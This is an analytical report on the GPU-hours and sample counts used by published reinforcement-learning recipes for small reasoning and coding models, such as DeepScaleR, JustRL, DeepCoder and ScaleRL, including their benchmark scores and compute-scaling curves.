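A closer comparison is SimpleRL-Zoo's GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which took 240 H100-hours and averaged 24.0% on AIME. Oat-Zero-7B took the equivalent of about 72 H100-hours and averaged about 28%. That could be a threefold saving in GPU time, but SimpleRL-Zoo allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens and used different software and settings, any of which might explain the difference.

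## DeepScaleR and later recipes that start from the same 1.5B model

Oat-Zero-7B and R1-Zero are hard to compare because they started from different models. One series of recipes avoids this problem by always starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the six models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning text. An early recipe in the series, DeepScaleR, came from Agentica, a group at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab. According to *DeepScaleR* (2025), the project's code page, Agentica released the model on 10 February 2025, about three weeks after DeepSeek-R1. Agentica's training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%.

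### DeepScaleR's three stages

Luo, Tan and colleagues collected about 40,000 competition problems, including AIME questions up to 2023. They removed duplicates, checked for overlap with the test sets and dropped problems that a program could not mark. The algorithm was GRPO with a KL penalty, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The unusual part was the length limit, which they raised twice during training. The model's download page, Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, describes each stage:

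| Length limit (tokens) | Generation rounds | Hardware | Responses per round | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1,040 | 8 A100s | 1,024 | 22.9 → 33 |
| 16K | 480 | 32 A100s | 2,048 | 33 → 43 |
| 24K | about 230 | 32 A100s | 2,048 | 38 → 43 |

Agentica and the later groups in the series call these rounds "steps", but each round supplies data for more than one update. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which reuses the settings from DeepScaleR's first stage, splits each round of 128 questions into two updates. The whole DeepScaleR run generated about 2.5 million responses.

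The scores have gaps at the start of the first and last stages. The first stage starts at 22.9% instead of 28.8%, presumably because Agentica measured it with the 8K limit in place, which cuts off some responses that would have ended correctly. The last stage starts five points below where the second one finished, with no explanation on the page. Perhaps the second stage's 43% was a high point on a noisy curve. On these figures, the 24K stage only brought the model back to a score it had already reached.

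Agentica says DeepScaleR surpassed o1-preview, which it lists at 40.0%. OpenAI reports 44.6% for o1-preview, which puts DeepScaleR about half a question behind. Since Agentica averaged 16 answers per question, a gap that small is best treated as a tie.

### Why a short limit saves compute at first

*FastCuRL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the starting model's wrong responses averaged about 53,000 characters and its correct ones 22,000. A limit on response length therefore mostly removes text that would have earned no reward.

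Suppose half of a model's responses take 5,000 tokens and the other half take 20,000. A limit of 8,000 tokens cuts the mean from 12,500 to 6,500, so the program generates and trains on about half as much text. The time per round can fall by more than half, because the GPUs must wait for the longest response, which is now 8,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Responses cut off at the limit score zero, so training also favors approaches that finish early, and the model enters the next stage with shorter responses.

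Song and colleagues found in DeepScaleR's training logs that about 42% of responses hit the 8K limit at the start of training. On hard problems that take 10,000 tokens, all eight responses may exceed the limit, and the model then learns nothing from those problems. Raising the limit later lets the model return to them.

### The claimed 18-fold saving

Luo and colleagues report that their run used 3,800 A100-hours and cost $4,500. They estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's experiments directly on a 1.5B model, with a context limit of 32K tokens or more and about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 A100-hours, and they claim an 18.42-fold reduction. They did not carry out the larger run, so nobody knows what score it would have reached.

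The estimate works out to 8.75 A100-hours per step, while DeepScaleR averaged 2.2. The 18-fold reduction in compute is thus a factor of 4.0 from using less compute per step, multiplied by a factor of 4.6 from taking 1,750 steps instead of 8,000. Shorter responses can explain the lower compute per step. The smaller number of steps has more to do with the goal, because DeepScaleR stopped at 43%, while DeepSeek's roughly 8,000 steps took a far larger model to 71%. A 1.5B run with a constant 32K limit might also have reached 43% well before step 8,000.

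Another reason the estimate may be too high is that DeepSeek had not yet disclosed its batch size of 512 responses. If Luo and colleagues assumed steps as large as their own, with 1,024 or 2,048 responses, they overstated the number of responses by a factor of two to four.

To measure how much compute the staging saves, a control run could start from the same distilled model, keep the limit at 24K or 32K throughout, and stop when it reaches 43%.

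### Adding the cost of the distilled model

Luo and colleagues credit the distilled starting model and the staged limits for the lower compute use, but their 3,800 hours do not include producing that model. The fine-tuning itself probably took little compute. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, which is a guess, one pass through DeepSeek's 800,000 examples takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the same length, DeepScaleR's 2.5 million responses take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the reference model's compute.

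The teacher took far more compute to train. DeepSeek used up to 147,000 H800-hours in total on R1-Zero, R1 and the training data, equivalent to about 440,000 A100-hours. Adding all of that to DeepScaleR's 3,800 hours gives about six times the 70,000-hour estimate, rather than one-eighteenth of it. Counting all of the teacher's compute against one student is harsh, since DeepSeek made six distilled models from the same data and gave them away. The 3,800-hour figure is right for a group that only wants a small model that scores 43%, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning now needed 18 times less compute.

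None of this affects comparisons within the series, because every recipe got the same model for free.

### FastCuRL, ProRL and BroRL

FastCuRL, which the Chinese company Tencent released in March 2025, used the same training problems as DeepScaleR. Song and colleagues had noticed that longer questions tend to draw longer responses, so they split the problems by question length. They trained the model on the short questions with an 8K limit, then on the full set with 16K, then on the long questions with 24K, and finally on the full set again with 16K.

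The resulting model matched DeepScaleR's 43.1% in about 860 rounds instead of 1,750, after adjusting both counts for the number of questions per round. The number of responses per question also varied, but the total number of responses was still about half, at roughly 1.2 million against 2.5 million. Further training at 16K raised the score to 49.6% after about 2,620 rounds. Song and colleagues used one machine with eight GPUs but don't report the type of GPU or the hours.

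The halving does not count the compute used to search for a schedule. Song and colleagues tried six combinations of limits and problem sets before settling on this one. They compared the combinations on the same five tests that they report, which slightly inflates the final score.

A replication suggests that DeepScaleR's training schedule was longer than necessary. *GRPO on DeepScaler*, a May 2025 guide from NVIDIA's NeMo RL, used the same three length limits but trained for 240 steps at 8K instead of 1,040. It then trained for 290 steps at 16K and 50 at 24K, for a total of 580 steps on eight H100s. NVIDIA says that the model passed "O1" on AIME 2024 at about 600 steps. This must mean o1-preview, since o1 scores 74%. The guide gives no exact score or training time, so the replication may have reached only o1-preview's 40% and not DeepScaleR's 43%.

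ProRL, NVIDIA's main effort on this starting model, instead trained for much longer. Its second version, from August 2025, had completed 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when NVIDIA continued the run for 535 more steps, the average mathematics score rose only from 61.7 to 62.0. Those steps took 134 hours on 64 H100s, or about 8,600 GPU-hours.

BroRL continued from the same 3,000-step model but sampled 512 responses to each question instead of 16. After 191 steps and about 11,100 H100-hours, the average had reached 63.0. The larger groups raised the share of responses that survived dynamic sampling from 41% to 62%, and the GPUs generated twice as many responses per second because the larger batches used them better. BroRL made training more efficient, but it started from a model that had already taken a great deal of compute to train.

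*BroRL* gives no total for ProRL's first 3,000 steps, but the later steps took about 0.8 H100-hours per thousand responses generated. A later group's estimate implies that the whole run used 33 million responses, which would take 27,000 H100-hours at that rate. This is probably too high, because most of ProRL's training had an 8K limit instead of the 16K used later. Even a tenth of it would exceed DeepScaleR's 3,800 A100-hours, which equal about 1,300 H100-hours. ProRL also trained on coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, so some of its compute went to skills that AIME does not test.

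### JustRL and the case for a fixed recipe

By late 2025, most recipes for this model combined several stages with changing token limits, length penalties or filtered questions. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any of that was necessary. It used plain GRPO without a KL penalty or dynamic sampling, adding only DAPO's higher upper clipping limit. It trained on DAPO's 17,000 questions and kept every setting fixed, including a 16K-token limit.

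Training ran for 4,380 rounds on 32 A800s, the export version of the A100, over about 15 days. That comes to about 11,500 GPU-hours. The model scored 52.6% on AIME 2024 and averaged 54.9% over nine mathematics tests. ProRL's second version got 51.9% and 53.1% when He and colleagues tested it in the same way. The AIME scores average 32 answers per question. (The caption to JustRL's training chart gives 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the table.)

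The JustRL paper also claims that its recipe used half of ProRL's compute. It measures compute as a token budget, the number of responses times the maximum length, which comes to 140 billion tokens for JustRL and 280 billion for ProRL. The ProRL figure assumes that dynamic sampling discarded half of the responses, and without that assumption the two budgets are about equal. The assumption is reasonable, given that 41% survived in ProRL's later steps. But JustRL's responses averaged only 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of the run, less than a third of the limit, so the budget overstates JustRL's compute more than threefold. If ProRL's responses were as long as JustRL's, ProRL used about 2.7 times JustRL's FLOP, counting 2 operations for discarded responses and 10 for kept ones.

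The same measure is wrong for DeepScaleR. ICLR Blogposts' *JustRL*, a longer version of the paper, lists a budget of 2.2 billion tokens, but the formula beside it gives 22 billion. The formula also uses 8 responses per question throughout, while Agentica lists 16 for the last two stages. Correcting this brings the total to about 36 billion, which means JustRL used four times DeepScaleR's budget, rather than the 65 times implied by the printed figure.

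Two experiments support the argument for simplicity. When He and colleagues added DAPO's penalty for overlong answers, AIME accuracy levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. When they also added DeepScaleR's more forgiving answer checker, it levelled off at 45%. In both cases the model's responses became less varied, which may explain the first result better than the second. The second result is odd because marking more correct answers as correct should not make a model worse. Each variant also seems to have had only one run.

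A short first stage was clearly not needed to keep GPU time per response low. DeepScaleR used about 1.5 A100-hours per thousand responses, and JustRL used about 1.3 A800-hours without an 8K stage. JustRL's responses shortened on their own, from 7,000 or 8,000 tokens to under 5,000 by round 1,000. Its newer software and lack of a reference model may account for some of its speed.

The recipe also worked on a second model without adjustment. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, which already scored 58.8% on AIME 2024, reached 69.7% after 3,440 rounds. Another recipe, QuestA, reached 71.6% from the same starting model by giving it partial solutions as hints. That 1.9-point gap between recipes is much smaller than the gap between the two JustRL models, where the better starting model finished 17 points higher after 940 fewer rounds.

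JustRL does not include a staged run with the same questions and settings. He and colleagues say they lacked the compute for extensive controlled comparisons, and they do not rule out that extra techniques help when compute is very limited or when a simple run stops improving. JustRL also levelled off. ICLR Blogposts lists three later checkpoints, up to round 4,860, with AIME scores between 51.2% and 54.1% and no gain in the nine-test average. The nearest thing to a counter-argument is BroRL, which reported 57.5%, although NVIDIA had not released the model and He and colleagues could not retest it. Other developers have found the simple recipe good enough to use. MiniCPM5-1B adopted it in May 2026, according to the project's code page, *JustRL* (2025).

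### Merging two checkpoints from one run

In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (October 2026), Yang, Fan and colleagues tried to get a better model out of a finished run. They followed JustRL's recipe and saved the model at intervals. The model scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 at round 2,600 and 50.8% at round 3,600.

They then subtracted the starting model's parameters from each of these two checkpoints, leaving only what training had changed. They used a matrix decomposition to find the dominant part of the later checkpoint's changes. The merged model keeps that part and takes the rest of its changes from the earlier checkpoint, which wrote shorter responses. It scored 54.2%, and the merge took 37 seconds on one GPU.

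If the gain is real, the last few points of a long run take almost no extra training compute, but the AIME result alone can't establish that it is real. Yang and colleagues averaged only four answers per question, and the later checkpoint's score varied across those four rounds with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the average is uncertain by about 4 points, more than the gain. They also found the rule for how much to keep from mathematics results, and the two neighbouring settings scored only 51.7% and 50.8%. The better evidence is that accuracy rose on all nine mathematics tests, by 2.1 points on average, and that the same rule gave a small gain on a 7B coding model.

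### Whether the compute to reach 43% fell

The table puts the series together. "Retested" scores come from He and colleagues, who tested the models under one set of conditions.

| Recipe | Date | Hardware | GPU-hours | Length limit | Responses generated | AIME 2024, own report | AIME 2024, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Feb 2025 | 8, then 32 A100s | 3,800 | 8K, 16K, 24K | 2.5 million | 43.1 | 40.2 |
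| FastCuRL-Preview | Mar 2025 | 8 GPUs | – | 8K, 16K, 24K, 16K | about 1.2 million | 43.1 | – |
| FastCuRL-V3 | 2025 | 8 GPUs | – | as above, then 16K | about 4.7 million | 49.6 | – |
| ProRL, version 2 | Aug 2025 | – | – | 8K, 16K, 8K | about 33 million | – | 51.9 |
| BroRL | Oct 2025 | 64 H100s | 11,100 on top of ProRL | 16K | 20 million on top of ProRL | 57.5 | – |
| JustRL | Nov 2025 | 32 A800s | 11,500 | 16K | 9.0 million | – | 52.6 |

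DeepScaleR first reached 43% at the end of its 16K stage, after about 2 million responses, and its final score was also 43%, after 2.5 million. FastCuRL reached the same score with about half as many responses. Both groups used GRPO on the same problems, so the saving, which came within a few weeks, was due to a better schedule. NVIDIA's shorter replication is consistent with this, as far as can be judged without its missing details.

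JustRL's crossing point has to be estimated because He and colleagues show the curve only as a chart. The starting model scored 29.9% in their tests, and Yang and colleagues' run of the same recipe had reached 47.5% by round 2,600. A straight line between those points passes 43% at about round 1,900, after 4 million responses and 5,100 A800-hours. Gains tend to slow during training, so the real crossing was probably earlier.

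The 43% target is slightly too high for a fair comparison with JustRL, since DeepScaleR scored only 40.2% under He and colleagues' conditions. The same line reaches 40.2% at about round 1,500, after 3.1 million responses and 4,000 A800-hours. DeepScaleR took 3,800 A100-hours, and the two chips do the same amount of arithmetic per hour. The 47.5% has an error of several points, so the estimate can't show whether the compute needed rose or fell modestly between February and November 2025, but there is no sign of a large fall.

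Apart from FastCuRL's early halving of compute, the later recipes mostly reached higher scores by using more compute. JustRL used three times as many GPU-hours as DeepScaleR and scored 12 points higher on the same test. ProRL and BroRL went further in the same direction. JustRL's main contribution was to reach ProRL's level with less compute.

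## DeepCoder and the compute cost of matching early coding results

In April 2025, two months after DeepScaleR, Agentica and the cloud company Together AI released DeepCoder-14B, a coding model built on one of DeepSeek's larger distilled models. It scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at their lowest reasoning effort. Agentica and Together AI also reported the training hardware and duration, which is rare for coding recipes.

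### Rewards from running tests

A model can sometimes guess an AIME answer, but *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) points out that guessing almost never produces a program that passes all its tests.

Weak tests are the bigger danger. If every test list has ten items, a program that compares every pair will pass, even though it would run out of time on a list of 100,000. Training then makes the model more likely to write such programs. Tests can also fail correct programs, for example when a problem has several valid outputs and the checker accepts only one.

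Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both kinds of error in *AceReason-Nemotron*, a recipe from NVIDIA. Adding problems whose tests sometimes failed correct programs made the model level off early. Adding problems with weak tests caused a sudden drop in accuracy midway through training. They also examined DeepCoder's training set and found wrong programs that passed all the selected tests but failed the official ones. DeepCoder still improved when trained on that data.

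Coding problems with reliable tests are scarce. In *Code-R1*, Liu and Zhang (2025) checked 26,000 problems from the TACO collection and kept 10,000. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered 105,000 mathematics problems but only 13,700 coding problems.

Running the tests also takes time. With 64 parallel workers, Chen and colleagues needed 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers and 552.4 seconds to check 1,024 programs, about 140 times as long. GPU-hours can overstate or understate the compute used for testing, since they count idle time if the GPUs wait for the results but omit the testing if other machines run it while the GPUs keep generating.

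### How Agentica trained DeepCoder

Luo, Tan and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They rejected several popular datasets because the problems were too easy or the tests were flawed or missing. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, the final set of about 24,000 problems had 16,000 from SYNTHETIC-1, 7,500 from a verified version of TACO and 600 from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench problems all predated August 2024, when the test window begins. Each problem needed at least five tests and an official solution that passed them all.

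A response earned the reward only if its program passed every test, or the 15 hardest when a problem had many, so a program that passed 14 of 15 tests got no reward, the same as one that passed none. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) later trained a 7B model on the same problems with a reward that kept the parts of the score separate and favored varied solutions. Their model solved more problems when it had many attempts, but plain GRPO did better with a single attempt, which is what the scores in this section measure.

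The download page for Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* lists the changes to GRPO. Agentica took the higher clipping limit and overlong filtering from DAPO. It dropped the KL penalty, as well as a bonus for high entropy that had made training collapse. It removed coding problems of unsuitable difficulty from part of the dataset before training instead of using dynamic sampling. Following DeepScaleR's staged approach, it raised the length limit from 16K to 32K tokens at step 180.

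### The scores beside o1 and o3-mini

Agentica tested the models on LiveCodeBench problems dated from August 2024 to the start of February 2025 and estimated their ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site. "Low" is OpenAI's name for the lowest reasoning-effort setting.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | Codeforces percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-14B | 60.6 | 1936 | 95.3 |
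| Starting model | 53.0 | 1791 | 92.7 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 1658 | 88.5 |
| o1-1217 (low) | 59.5 | 1991 | 96.1 |
| o3-mini (low) | 60.9 | 1918 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8 | 1948 | 95.4 |

This window has 279 problems, so the gap between o1 and o3-mini is about four problems, and DeepCoder falls between them. The low effort setting makes the target easier, though. DeepSeek's table lists o1-1217 at 63.4%, and Chen and colleagues list o3-mini at 67.4% with medium effort. The starting model already scored ten points above o1-preview on coding, so it needed no reinforcement learning to match it.

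Part of DeepCoder's gain also comes from longer responses at test time. With a 32K-token limit, it scored 57.9%, compared with 53.0% for the starting model. Raising the limit to 64K increased DeepCoder's score to 60.6% but did not improve the starting model's. With a 16K limit, DeepCoder scored 45.6%, nearly five points below the starting model at the same limit, because many of its responses were cut off.

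Agentica credits overlong filtering for DeepCoder's ability to use the extra length. However, in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the filter helped at training limits of 8K and 16K but could lower scores at 32K.

The Codeforces ratings are harder to compare across groups. Agentica rates the starting model at 1791, while Chen and colleagues list it at 1481.

### The cost in GPU-hours and FLOP

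Training DeepCoder took two and a half weeks on 32 H100s. That is 13,440 H100-hours, which would cost about $27,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, count 650 steps of 1,024 responses for DeepCoder, or about 666,000 responses. Average length grew from 8,000 to 17,500 tokens during training, according to The Decoder. Taking 12,500 as a rough mean gives

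650 × 1,024 × 12,500 × (14 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about a tenth of the estimate for R1-Zero, and it implies that the GPUs averaged 2% of their peak speed.

Test execution may explain some of the idle time. At the speed Chen and colleagues measured, checking 650 batches of 1,024 programs would take 100 hours, nearly a quarter of the run, compared with 42 minutes for the same number of mathematics answers. *DeepCoder*, the project's code page (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025), describes software that overlaps generation, testing and updates, which made training 1.4 times as fast for mathematics and twice as fast for coding. The page mentions using this software on a 1.5B model, so the 13,440 hours may not reflect the speedup. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 2.77 times from a similar approach.

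The cost of running the tests is uncertain. Together AI's *Together Code Interpreter* (2025) says that Agentica ran tests on batches of 1,024 problems at 3 cents per problem. At that price for every problem in all 650 batches, the total would be about $20,000, not far below the cost of the GPUs. But 3 cents buys an hour-long session that can run many programs, so keeping 100 sessions open for the whole run would have cost $1,260.

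### Other open coding recipes

The table compares DeepCoder with three other recipes. It lists each model's scores before and after training, with test-time limits of 32K tokens for the first three models and 40K for NousCoder.

| Model | Starting model | Hardware and time | LiveCodeBench window | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32 H100s, 420 hours | Aug 2024 – Feb 2025 | 53.0 → 57.9 |
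| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 128 H100s | Aug 2024 – Feb 2025 | 53.1 → 61.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 128 H100s | Feb – May 2025 | 47.9 → 54.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 309 hours | Aug 2024 – Feb 2025 | 57.2 → 63.0 |
| NousCoder-14B | Qwen3-14B | 48 B200s, 4 days | Aug 2024 – May 2025 | 60.8 → 63.4 |

AceReason-Nemotron started from the same model as DeepCoder and scored three points higher in the same window. Chen and colleagues trained it on mathematics first, which alone raised its coding score to 58.6%. Training on code then added 2.5 points. Most of the improvement in coding therefore came from mathematics training, where answers take almost no time to check. The 128 H100s amount to 3,072 GPU-hours per day, but without the number of days, there is no total to compare with DeepCoder's.

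The timing table for Skywork-OR1-32B, which trained on mathematics and code together, gives hours but not the number of GPUs. The run took 309 hours, of which 223 went to generating responses, 27 to updates and 59 to everything else, including checking answers. The Skywork team measured generation speed on 32 to 256 H800s. If the run used a number of GPUs in that range, it took between 9,900 and 79,000 GPU-hours. The true figure is probably not near the bottom, because the run generated about 4.3 million responses, and if they averaged 10,000 tokens, 32 GPUs would have had to sustain about 30% of their peak speed throughout.

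Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, from early 2026, reused DeepCoder's problems with a newer starting model. The run took 4,608 B200-hours, or roughly 10,000 H100-hours, since a B200 does a little over twice as much arithmetic per hour as an H100. The starting model already solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 problems on every attempt, so it had little to learn from them. The three variants of the algorithm that Nous Research tried scored within 0.3 points of one another at the 40K limit. The model's headline score of 67.9% comes from doubling that limit at test time.

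Several 2026 papers on code training report GPU-hours but had other aims:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) lists about 610 H100-hours for a single run on a 7B model and 11,300 for one on a 32B model. It ran six versions of each to compare one setting, which brought the totals to about 3,600 and 67,600.
- *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) trained models to write faster programs, using about 1,500 H100-hours for a 7B model and 9,200 for a 32B model. Before that, it fine-tuned them on 52 billion tokens. For the 7B model this took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, twice the estimate for DeepCoder's whole run.
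- *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) used 720 H100-hours on DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model and 960 on the 7B one, training them to write tests as well as programs.

All of these single runs used fewer GPU-hours than DeepCoder, but they don't show what it would now cost to reach DeepCoder's score.

### Why the date windows cannot be mixed

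With a 32K limit, the same DeepCoder model scored 57.9% on the problems from August 2024 to February 2025 and 50.4% on those from February to May 2025. This 7.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points that DeepCoder gained at this limit from 13,440 GPU-hours of training.

AceReason-Nemotron-14B scores higher than DeepCoder in both windows, by 61.1% to 57.9% in the older one and 54.9% to 50.4% in the newer. Comparing DeepCoder's 57.9% from the older window with AceReason-Nemotron's 54.9% from the newer one would wrongly suggest that coding models got worse between April and May 2025.

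Version labels don't solve this. NVIDIA uses "v6" for the problems from February to May 2025, while Nous Research uses it for everything from August 2024 to May 2025, a set of 454 problems. If 279 of those are the older problems and 175 the newer ones, DeepCoder's score on Nous Research's version would be

(279 × 57.9 + 175 × 50.4)/454 = 55.0%

NousCoder's starting model already scored 60.8% on that set, well ahead of DeepCoder. *ReCode* (2025) uses yet another window, from October 2024 to February 2025.

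Agentica's table and DeepSeek's own cover roughly the same months, but DeepSeek-R1 gets 62.8% in Agentica's and 65.9% in DeepSeek's, so similar dates don't guarantee comparable scores.

### One comparable pair

The 2026 experiment by Ritter and colleagues comes closest to repeating DeepCoder with less compute. They used the same starting model and matched DeepCoder's score on the same LiveCodeBench window with roughly 220,000 responses, about a third as many as DeepCoder used.

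Their algorithm, OAPL, lets the model keep learning from responses that an older copy of it wrote. For each question it calculates a baseline

V = β ln[(1/G) Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/β)]

and then adjusts the model to make

β ln(pᵢ/sᵢ) as close as possible to rᵢ − V

where rᵢ is the score of response i, G is the number of responses, pᵢ is the model's current probability of writing response i and sᵢ is the older copy's probability. The setting β controls how far the model may move. If two of eight responses are correct and β is 1, V is 0.36. The target for a correct response is then 1.9 times its old probability, and the target for a wrong one is 0.7 times. Because the targets are fixed, the responses remain usable as the model changes. In the coding experiments, the copy that generated them was up to 400 updates behind.

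OAPL used a third as many responses as DeepCoder, which is 1.6 halvings. Ritter and colleagues' paper came out in March 2026, 11 months after DeepCoder, so the formula gives a halving time of about seven months. This estimate is based on one pair of runs and counts only responses. If OAPL trained on each response twice and DeepCoder once, the reduction in FLOP would be about 40% instead of two-thirds. DeepCoder may also have reached its best score before its last step, which would make the reduction even smaller.

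DeepCoder is the only one of these recipes with both a full GPU-hour total and a score from this starting model and window. One data point is not yet enough to measure how fast the GPU time needed to match o1 or o3-mini on coding has been falling.

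## ScaleRL: recipes compared under equal conditions

Most of the comparisons so far are between runs by different groups, so differences in starting model, questions, hardware or software could explain part of the gap. In October 2025, researchers from Meta and five other institutions avoided much of this problem by running the competing recipes themselves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, covers more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of mathematics problems. The researchers combined the choices that worked best into their own recipe, ScaleRL, and trained one model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours.

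### One model and one set of problems

The GPUs were Nvidia GB200s, which do at least twice as much arithmetic per hour as H800s. The longest run therefore had more than twice the computing capacity of R1-Zero's 101,000 hours.

Before reinforcement learning, the group fine-tuned the 8B model on 32 billion tokens of reasoning text. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the estimate for DeepCoder's whole run. The model was therefore closer to a distilled model than to a base model when reinforcement learning began.

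The questions came from Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of them at random and had the model answer each one 16 times every 100 updates. The share of correct answers, or pass rate, replaces an AIME score. Each problem counts for 0.1 percentage points instead of AIME's 3.3, which makes the curves much smoother.

The held-back problems resemble the training problems more closely than an outside exam does. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while their pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising. A saving measured at a fixed pass rate may therefore not carry over to a fixed AIME score.

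A standard run used 768 responses per update, 16 for each of 48 questions. Each response was limited to about 14,000 tokens. When the reasoning ran too long, the program inserted a sentence saying that time was up, so that the model would still give an answer.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe each run with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate before training. The other three numbers come from fitting the curve to the run:

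- A is the ceiling.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain.
- B is the steepness. With B at 2, a run has made 80% of its gain at twice the midpoint and 94% at four times the midpoint. With B at 1, it has made 67% and 80%.

The group left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the questions, because the pass rate rises quickly there and does not follow the curve well. To test how well the curve predicts later results, the group fitted it to the long run's first 50,000 hours. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645 and closely matched the next 50,000 hours. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the same data, or 0.74 without the first 5,000 hours. Three repeats of a shorter ScaleRL run had ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so the group treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

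Ceilings estimated from short runs are less reliable. Most tests of individual choices lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. At about 1.5 hours per update, the group had 13 to 17 measurements after the cutoff from which to estimate three numbers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, fits training data about as well as the S-shaped curve. In mathematics, both gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used for fitting.

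*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that most of its runs ended before the curve flattened, and it could fit a ceiling only for its smallest models, which had 20 million parameters. The method did work in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which used the same curve for theorem proving. The fitted ceiling there moved by only 1.1% when some of the data was left out.

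### The compute needed for a target

The curve can be turned around to give the compute for any pass rate. Let p be the fraction of the possible gain that the target requires:

p = (R − R₀)/(A − R₀)

The curve then becomes p = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), so (C_mid/C)^B = (1 − p)/p, and

C = C_mid · (p/(1 − p))^(1/B)

At p = 0.5 this gives C = C_mid. As the target approaches the ceiling, p approaches 1 and the compute grows without limit.

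Khatri and colleagues give these fitted values for ScaleRL and some of its variants:

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 32,000-token limit | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

This example compares the standard recipe with the one that has a longer token limit. The paper doesn't state R₀, so the calculation assumes 0.30. To reach a pass rate of 0.60, the standard recipe needs p = 0.30/0.31 = 0.968, which gives 2,542 × 30^(1/1.92), or about 14,900 GPU-hours.

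| Target pass rate | Standard limit, GPU-hours | Longer limit, GPU-hours | Longer ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3,500 | 13,400 | 3.9 |
| 0.55 | 5,300 | 18,800 | 3.5 |
| 0.60 | 14,900 | 30,800 | 2.1 |
| 0.608 | 35,000 | 34,600 | 1.0 |
| 0.63 | never | 57,800 | – |

The standard recipe looks almost four times as efficient at a score of 0.50, only twice as efficient at 0.60 and no better at 0.608. Above 0.61 there is no ratio to calculate, because the standard recipe never scores that high. Two people comparing these two recipes could therefore report quite different compute savings, depending on the score they chose. The pattern also fits the reasoning behind DeepScaleR's schedule, which started with a short limit and raised it later.

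The assumed R₀ has little effect on the ratios. Using 0.20 instead of 0.30 raises the GPU-hours by about a fifth, but the ratios at 0.50 and 0.60 stay the same to one decimal place. An error in the ceiling matters far more. If the standard recipe's true ceiling were 0.63, with B and C_mid unchanged, the recipe would reach 0.60 in 8,400 GPU-hours, but with a ceiling of 0.59 it would never get there. The same errors would only shift the estimate for 0.50 to between about 3,200 and 3,900 GPU-hours, so compute ratios are much more reliable for targets well below both recipes' ceilings.

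### Five recipes on the same model

The group trained its model with versions of four published recipes and compared them with ScaleRL:

| Recipe | Loss function | Generation and training | 32-bit last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (DeepSeek) | GRPO, clipping limit 0.2 | In turns | – |
| DAPO | DAPO, limits 0.2 and 0.26 | In turns | – |
| Magistral | DAPO | Continuous (PipelineRL) | – |
| MiniMax | CISPO | In turns | Yes |
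| ScaleRL | CISPO | Continuous (PipelineRL) | Yes |

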